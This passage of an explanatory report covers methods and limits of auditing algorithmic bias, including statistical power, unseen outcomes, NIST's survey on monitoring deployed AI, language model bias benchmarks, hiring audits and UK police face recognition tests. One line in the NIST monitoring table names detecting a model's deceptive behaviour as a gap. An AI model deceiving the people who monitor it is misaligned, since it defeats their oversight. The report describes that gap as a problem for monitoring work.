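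Looking only at larger groups can hide the problem. If the employer selects 30 per cent of older black women and 50 per cent of everyone else, it selects 48 per cent of black applicants overall. The 20-point gap then shows up as a 2-point gap, which would take almost 10,000 people per group to detect.

An employer that checks every combination risks false alarms instead. With 50 comparisons at the 5 per cent level, it should expect two or three even if its program treats everyone alike. Testing each comparison at the 0.1 per cent level would prevent most of them but raise the number of people needed in each group from 390 to about 850.

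McCartan and colleagues use a statistical method called partial pooling for neighbourhoods with few members of a racial group. It moves a small group's estimate towards what the data on similar groups would predict, and moves it further when the group has fewer members. An employer with only 25 older black women among its applicants would get a steadier estimate for them by also using its results for younger black women and older white women. But if older black women face a disadvantage that neither of those groups shares, pooling will make it look smaller than it is. Employers could combine their records instead, though they may use different programs and define "selected" differently.

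### Outcomes that nobody observes

Lenders only learn whether someone repays a loan if they approve it, and employers only have job ratings for the people they hire.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from one group, approves 600 and sees 540 of those borrowers repay. It does not know how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. Its false negative rate, the share of good borrowers it rejected, is zero if none would have and 43 per cent (400 of 940) if all would have. The lender's records are consistent with any rate in that range, so the rate could be higher or lower than another group's.

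The most direct remedy is to approve a few rejected applicants at random. If the lender lent to 40 of the 400 and 20 repaid, it could estimate that 200 of the 400 would have repaid. The false negative rate would then be 200/740, or 27 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 20 to 33 per cent.

The experiment would also produce 20 bad loans, which would cost the lender money and could leave the borrowers worse off than if they had been rejected. A court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random to test a risk score. The hospital in the earlier example had recruiters read a random tenth of the rejected résumés. This is safer, but it shows only what recruiters think of the applicants, not how well the applicants would have done the job.

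### Outcomes shaped by past decisions

Recorded outcomes can mislead too. Suppose 40 per cent of the people in each of two groups commit another offence after leaving prison, but police catch half of the reoffenders in group A and three-quarters of those in group B. The recorded rates are 20 per cent for group A and 30 per cent for group B. A program that predicts these records perfectly will rate group B as more dangerous, and an audit that uses the same records will find no error.

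If police then use the predictions to decide where to patrol, they may catch 40 per cent of group A's reoffenders and 85 per cent of group B's. The recorded rates become 16 and 34 per cent, although nobody's behaviour has changed. The program's developers could mistake these rates for proof that its predictions were right, and retraining it on the new records would widen the gap again.

Lending can produce the same kind of feedback. A lender that wrongly rejects someone denies them the chance to build a repayment record, which makes their next application look weaker. A lender that charges a group higher interest makes that group's loans harder to repay, then counts the defaults as evidence that the group is risky.

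An analyst can reduce this problem by using a measure that does not depend on the decision being examined. For example, surveys of crime victims include offences that the police never recorded, and sending some patrols to randomly chosen areas would show how much crime the usual routes miss. But victims often cannot identify the offender, so a survey may correct a neighbourhood's crime rate without showing which individuals a program has rated wrongly.

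### Staff decisions and changing conditions

Final decisions can differ from a program's recommendations. In the invented figures below, a benefits office's program recommends approval for the same number of people in each group, but staff overrule it unevenly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Recommended by the program | 50 | 50 |
| Rejected by the program, approved by staff | 10 | 2 |
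| Recommended by the program, rejected by staff | 3 | 8 |
| Finally approved | 57 | 44 |

A test of the program alone would find no difference in approval rates, but the office approves 13 fewer people from group B. Recording both the program's recommendation and the final decision would reveal this. Those records would not show whether staff had good reasons, such as documents that the program never saw, so the office would also need to ask staff to explain their decisions and have someone review a sample.

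The people who apply can change as well. If a hiring program selects 60 per cent of experienced applicants and 20 per cent of inexperienced ones, and the share of group B's applicants with experience falls from a half to a quarter, the group's selection rate drops from 40 to 30 per cent even though the software has not changed. Comparing applicants with similar experience would explain the drop but divide the data into smaller groups.

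Collecting data for longer produces a larger sample, but the system may change in the meantime. An employer that receives 100 applications a month from group B needs about four months to reach 390. If its vendor updates the program every three months, no version will be in use long enough to detect a 10-point gap.

### NIST's survey of monitoring problems

NIST examined these difficulties more broadly in AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published in March 2026. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected what practitioners and researchers had said about monitoring AI after release, starting with 23 papers and expanding to 87. CAISI also held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of NIST's AI consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme.

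The researchers distinguish gaps, which are neglected subjects, from barriers, which are known obstacles. They sort monitoring into six categories.

| Category | What monitoring should establish | Gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Comparing models, setting baselines, detecting drift, missing correct answers, the effort of long-term tracking |
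| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Indirect costs, records scattered across computers |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent and its outputs are good | Little knowledge of who the users are, what they intend and how people and AI influence each other; unused data on usage; the burden of collecting feedback |
| Security | Whether the system resists attack and misuse | Detecting deceptive behaviour by a model |
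| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and other rules | Little tracking of violations of terms of service, complicated policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing | Defining measures of benefit, recording harm spread over many people, tracing the effects of open-weight models |

Other problems affect every category. Organisations lack trusted standards for monitoring, share little information and often cannot see inside the models they use. Technology changes quickly, monitoring is expensive, and companies have little incentive to disclose incidents.

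None of the six categories is about bias. Discrimination could come under compliance or large-scale impacts, and one participant asked how to tell whether certain groups suffer a disproportionate share of harmful events. But an organisation could monitor all six categories without comparing any groups. Several of the gaps would affect such a comparison, especially the lack of correct answers and of information about users. Participants also worried that monitoring could invade users' privacy, and collecting data on their race or disability would add to that risk.

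The survey is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how common each problem is or test any solution. CAISI did not record the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The three attendance figures add up to 216, although the document gives a total of over 250. It focuses mainly on generative AI, which may explain why it contains little about problems such as those posed by a lender's rejected applicants. Four of its eight authors had left NIST by the time it was published.

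Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues suggest may mean that researchers have neglected them. Schwartz and Waters, who have a similar concern, use the term "user entropy" for the varied ways people phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt a system to their own purposes. They argue that benchmarks treat this variation as noise, although it can determine whether a system succeeds.

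### Short bias tests and longer answers

Variation among users matters particularly for language models, because people can ask a chatbot anything. Developers often measure bias with short questions that are easy to score. In the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a typical item is a statement that Maria and John often go to the gym together, followed by a question about who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype.

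*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests cannot capture the complexity of real conversations. In *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the format affects the results by turning multiple-choice questions from BBQ into story openings for models to continue. The bias they measured in the stories was inconsistent with the multiple-choice results.

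Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for gender and occupation in *Bias in Language Models*. Their short test gives a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "nurse is", and measures how likely the next word is to be male or female. For the longer tests, they had models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary customers and exercises for people learning English, and they counted the pronouns in each text. They covered 40 occupations and generated at least 30 texts per occupation for each task.

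They calculated three measures of bias. Neutrality is the average size of the difference between the male and female shares, skew is the average difference in favour of men, and stereotype is the average difference in favour of whichever sex dominates the occupation. A model that makes 70 per cent of carpenters and 30 per cent of nurses male scores 0.4 on neutrality and stereotype but zero on skew, because the two differences cancel out.

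In the version published in July 2025, which covers nine models, Lum and colleagues found no significant correlation between the short and long tests. Choosing the least biased model by the short test was no better than choosing at random. But with only nine models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to count as significant, so a moderate link is still possible, though the study shows that nobody should assume a strong one.

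In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used data from 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that two benchmarks measuring the same quality should rank models similarly. After excluding eight benchmarks with unreliable or barely distinguishable results, they found that bias benchmarks often agreed only weakly with one another. A model's ranking for racial bias on one benchmark was closer to its ranking for gender bias on the same benchmark than to its ranking for racial bias on another.

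BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.15 higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This makes sense, because a model can answer "John" through poor reasoning as well as through prejudice. It matters to buyers because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish for a new commercial model, and a higher score may reflect better reasoning rather than less bias.

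Desai and colleagues do not conclude that all the bias benchmarks are badly made. Bias may consist of several separate problems, so a model can do well at avoiding one and badly at avoiding another. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which influences many scores at once. Either way, a single score is a poor summary of how biased a model is.

A model's general quality does not reliably predict how biased it is, so bias has to be tested separately. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined 24 reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Those that scored higher on a general benchmark tended to be better at avoiding racial stereotypes (a correlation of 0.56) and religious ones (0.52), but their scores had almost no relation to the amount of gender bias on another test (−0.09).

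### How a test signals who is asking

To find out whether a chatbot treats black and white users differently, a tester has to indicate the user's race somehow. Many testers use first names and assume that other signals would give the same result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law, where the right answer never depended on the user's race or sex. The requests signalled race through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a direct statement.

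The three models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, gave nine combinations of model and subject. In eight of the nine, at least one signal showed an advantage for black users and another showed an advantage for white users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Signals conflicted in the same way for men and women in eight of nine combinations. A tester who used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of the difference in 32.4 per cent of cases for race and 22.6 per cent for gender.

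With so many requests, even tiny differences can be statistically significant, so some of these reversals may have little practical effect. The majority result is also not necessarily right. The dialect result differed from the majority in six of the nine combinations for race, but it may be the most relevant one for a user who writes in that dialect.

The signals differ in how clearly they indicate race and in what else they change in a request. GPT-5.2 identified users as black in 99.3 per cent of requests that stated this directly, but in only 9.7 per cent of those in African American English. Dialect also changes vocabulary and sentence structure. A model can therefore treat a group differently without identifying it. OLMo 2, one of the smaller models, never inferred from dialect that a user was black, yet its answers varied more with dialect than the other models' did.

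*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that measured bias also changes systematically with the wording of the question, depending on whether it asks a model to compare groups or to consider each separately. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic signals and reporting the result for each, with the range, instead of an average. This prevents a tester from presenting one result as the whole answer, but to estimate the overall effect, the tester still needs to know how often real users give each signal.

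### Testing a particular use

The best available remedy is to test the model on the task people will use it for, with free-form answers and several ways of signalling who the user is. Reading all the answers would take a long time, so researchers increasingly have another model grade them. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a Claude model's grades matched a person's on 98.8 per cent of 720 answers. That is encouraging, but the person was one of the paper's authors and knew what the study was meant to show. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks graded by a model tend to resemble one another even when they are supposed to measure different qualities.

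Results from tests of particular uses are also hard to generalise. Lum and colleagues found that bias in bedtime stories, customer descriptions and language exercises was mostly uncorrelated, so a school choosing a model for language exercises could not rely on its good result for bedtime stories. They suggest research with people on how biased texts affect readers.

A test can cover realistic subjects and still differ from real use. *AgentFairBench* (2026) examines whether AI agents discriminate when they act on invented cases in hiring, lending and medical triage. One practitioner in each field reviewed the cases, and the model had to give only a decision and a score. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown whether the differences they measured would appear in real cases.

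## 2019 to 2026: what audits of systems in use have found

An audit of a system in use has to establish what happened to the people the system turned down. This is easier in medicine than in hiring or lending, because patients keep seeing doctors whether or not a program selects them for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues relied on this to study a commercial program that affected millions of people and that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs.

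The researchers had access to a large teaching hospital's records, including the program's risk scores and the diagnoses, test results and costs of 6,079 patients who identified as black and 43,539 who identified as white. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent were automatically considered for extra care. At that cut-off, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

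The program's developers had trained it to predict medical costs instead of illness. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), its cost predictions were equally good for black and white patients. But black patients had less access to care, so their care cost about $1,800 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of conditions.

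To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with the sickest black patients below it until no black patient below was sicker than a white patient above. This raised the black share of those above the cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A real program would achieve less, because it has to predict illness in advance. When the researchers trained new versions on the hospital's data, black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top group in the version that predicted costs and 26.7 per cent in the one that predicted chronic conditions.

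The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limit the researchers acknowledged, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. But the developer found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. The 2025 study's measure, AEquity, offers a way to catch such mistakes earlier. It identified the least biased outcome to predict using data from only 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available.

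### New York City's hiring audits

Few outside researchers get access to records like the hospital's. New York City instead requires employers to produce evidence. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that largely determines hiring or promotion decisions. Employers must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use the software, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

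The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Hispanic women. If the software gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although it might have to defend that decision under discrimination law.

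An audit can meet these requirements and still miss discrimination. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 45 of them are men, a man is nine times as likely as a woman to get an interview.

The city also lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same software, which can hide differences. If one employer selects 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, and another of the same size does the reverse, the combined ratio is 1. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, and they do not have to examine age, disability or whether the rejected applicants could have done the job.

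For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found published audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. An applicant cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing was breaking the law, used no such software, or decided that its software fell outside the definition.

New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, in December 2025. His staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). They concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble with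 employers that did not disclose their use of AI, according to an announcement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It has agreed to adopt most of DiNapoli's recommendations. His figures concern enforcement and do not measure how many of the companies' tools discriminated.

### Face searches by the British police

British police search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for people who appear in CCTV footage, phone videos and other images. They make about 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) published by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's counterpart to NIST, to test the search software, and published the results in December 2025.

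The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the version the police were using, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5. The testers photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). They built a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, black and white people and between men and women. They ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs they had added to the database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not in it. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

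For each threshold, the table shows how often the software found people who were in the database and how often it returned someone else when the person was not in it.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | Black women | Black men | Asian people | White people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 43.7% | 11.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
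| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9 per cent for black women and 0.1 per cent for white women, almost a hundredfold difference. That ratio is very uncertain because the rate for white women comes from about one mistake in roughly 800 searches. The gap is well established, however, since the standard error of the rate for black women was only 2.6 points. At a threshold of 0.70, the ratio fell to about five, but the software returned a wrong person in seven out of ten searches for black women who were not in the database.

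At 0.90 the software produced no false positives, but it missed 13 per cent of the black people who were in the database, 9 per cent of the white people and 2 per cent of the Asian people.

The results also depend on whom the police search for. The testers calculated who would appear at the top of the list at a threshold of 0.70 if searches for people not in the database had the same mix of groups as arrests. Among the six groups, Black women were 1 per cent of arrests but would be 9 per cent of the people wrongly returned. Asian men were 7 per cent of arrests and would be 27 per cent of those wrongly returned, while white men were 69 per cent and would be 29 per cent. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

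These rates are not estimates for real searches. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, while police often have only a blurred CCTV image. The test database was about a hundredth the size of the real one, and a larger database tends to produce more false positives at the same threshold. Its equal mix of groups also differed from the mix of people the police arrest.

### How the police and the government responded

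According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The chiefs ordered a higher match threshold, which cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the next month.

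Judging that decision requires knowing how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 removed more than 90 per cent of the false positives and less than 1 per cent of the correct matches. The police may have lost more correct matches because their photographs are worse. They could have measured the loss by recording whether each lead turned out to be the right person.

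The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using, but the Home Office said that at that threshold the software found the right person in over 99 per cent of searches. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large. Yet the Home Office described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had learned of the bias only the week before, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

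The Home Office's main defence was that trained staff check every match, a step the laboratory had not tested. It asked the police inspectorate to investigate. In November 2026 the inspectors reported that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that in a few cases officers had relied too heavily on matches, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, adds that police did not always log their searches. Of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74 per cent returned at least one possible match.

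As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but such reports are unreliable if officers do not keep full records. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that police held Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, for almost ten hours over a burglary in a city he had never visited. The software had wrongly matched him to another man of south Asian heritage.

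The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025), on the laboratory's test of that algorithm, says it has settings with no significant variation between groups. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) restates this as "without bias", and by then the expected introduction had moved from 2026 to 2027. The new algorithm may well be fairer, but a lack of statistically significant differences does not prove that there are none. The old software also had a setting, 0.85, at which differences in false positives were too small to reach significance in a test with 401 volunteers.

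### What NIST's rankings could have told the police

The police could have learned from NIST's published results that they needed a newer algorithm. The version they used dates from 2020, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The false match rate for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, was 1.9 per cent with a 2018 algorithm and 0.5 per cent with one that Cognitec submitted to NIST in 2024. NIST also found in 2019 that some of Idemia's search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups.

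A ranking by overall accuracy would have been a poor guide for the police, who would have needed NIST's separate results for each group. CaraComp cites a Federation of American Scientists finding that the most accurate system in March 2025 had a false positive rate for West African women over 65 that was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

Even with those results, they would not have known which threshold to use. Cognitec's submissions to NIST differ from the algorithms in its products. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives a model for predicting search errors from one-to-one results, but only for software that searches by making separate comparisons. A force could use NIST's tests to draw up a shortlist, but to decide how to run the chosen system it would still have to test its installed version on its own kinds of photographs and check how officers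 use the results.

### Language models and invented applicants

Researchers can test a language model without an employer's or a hospital's permission, because they can write the cases themselves. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned social identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points at a given cut-off.

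*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical details but different descriptions of the patient. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having high incomes.

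When only the description changes, a difference in the results is strong evidence that the description caused it. But no employer used these scores to hire anyone, and no doctor acted on the recommendations, even in the cases that came from real patients. An employer might use different instructions, a different cut-off or a newer model, and Tonneau and colleagues found that signalling race in another way can reverse the result. The hospital records used by Obermeyer and colleagues show how a program scored real patients, but the researchers could not randomly assign patients' race and had to work out the cause from costs and diagnoses.

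### Mobley v. Workday

Job applicants rarely see how a program scored them, and a lawsuit may be their only way to find out. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the recruitment software company Workday in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its platform. He alleges discrimination based on age, race and disability.

On 16 May 2025, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday objected that its tools could affect applicants differently at different employers. Lin held that Mobley had adequately alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's recommendation system, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches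 Next Stage* (2025). She did not find that Workday had discriminated. The standard of proof at this stage is low, and Workday can ask the court to break up the collective once the parties have exchanged evidence, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

People had until 7 March 2026 to join the case. Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had agreed. Lin ruled against Workday and in July 2026 refused to let it appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The federal employment commission had supported Mobley earlier in the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the commission later deleted the guidance it had relied on. But Mobley can continue without the commission's help.

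The most useful evidence would be Workday's recommendation for each applicant, along with the applicant's age and the employer's decision. Experts could then compare recommendation rates by age across many employers, a comparison New York's audits don't have to include. They would need records of younger applicants and of people who did not join the case, because those who joined are not a random sample. To estimate false negative rates, they would also need evidence of who was qualified. The public may see little of this, since a court can seal commercial records and a settlement could end the case before trial.

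### Who can obtain which evidence

The table compares three kinds of auditor by the evidence they can usually obtain.

| Auditor | Evidence available | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator, or an auditor it hires | Real cases, scores and final decisions | Differences in what actually happened | The operator may choose a flattering measure or withhold the results |
| Outsiders with matched test cases | A system's responses to cases they wrote | Whether changing one detail changes the response | They may be unable to test the installed version or see what staff do with its output |
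| An authority with legal access | Records and testimony it can demand | What happened, and what the organisation knew | Cases are slow, and much of the evidence may stay confidential |

Essex Police paused its live face recognition after an academic study found that the cameras were significantly more likely to identify black people, according to Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The ICO, which made the pause public, has audited several forces and plans to publish lessons for all of them, according to its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

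US regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition in its stores. They cited higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly black and Asian communities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The British government plans a watchdog that could seek court injunctions against police forces, and wants to require independent bias tests.

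NIST's methods can help all three kinds of auditor. An operator can follow the AI RMF's advice to measure harms separately for each group. Outsiders who submit the same résumé many times can use NIST's statistical guidance to avoid counting each repeat as new evidence. An authority could adapt NIST's face recognition tests, as long as it also examined the threshold and the work of the officers who review matches.

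NIST has no power to make Workday hand over its recommendations, a police department disclose its threshold or a hospital release its patients' records. It can test algorithms that developers choose to submit and analyse data that others agree to share. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the bias because a hospital gave them its records, and Mobley's lawyers will have to rely on the court to order disclosure.
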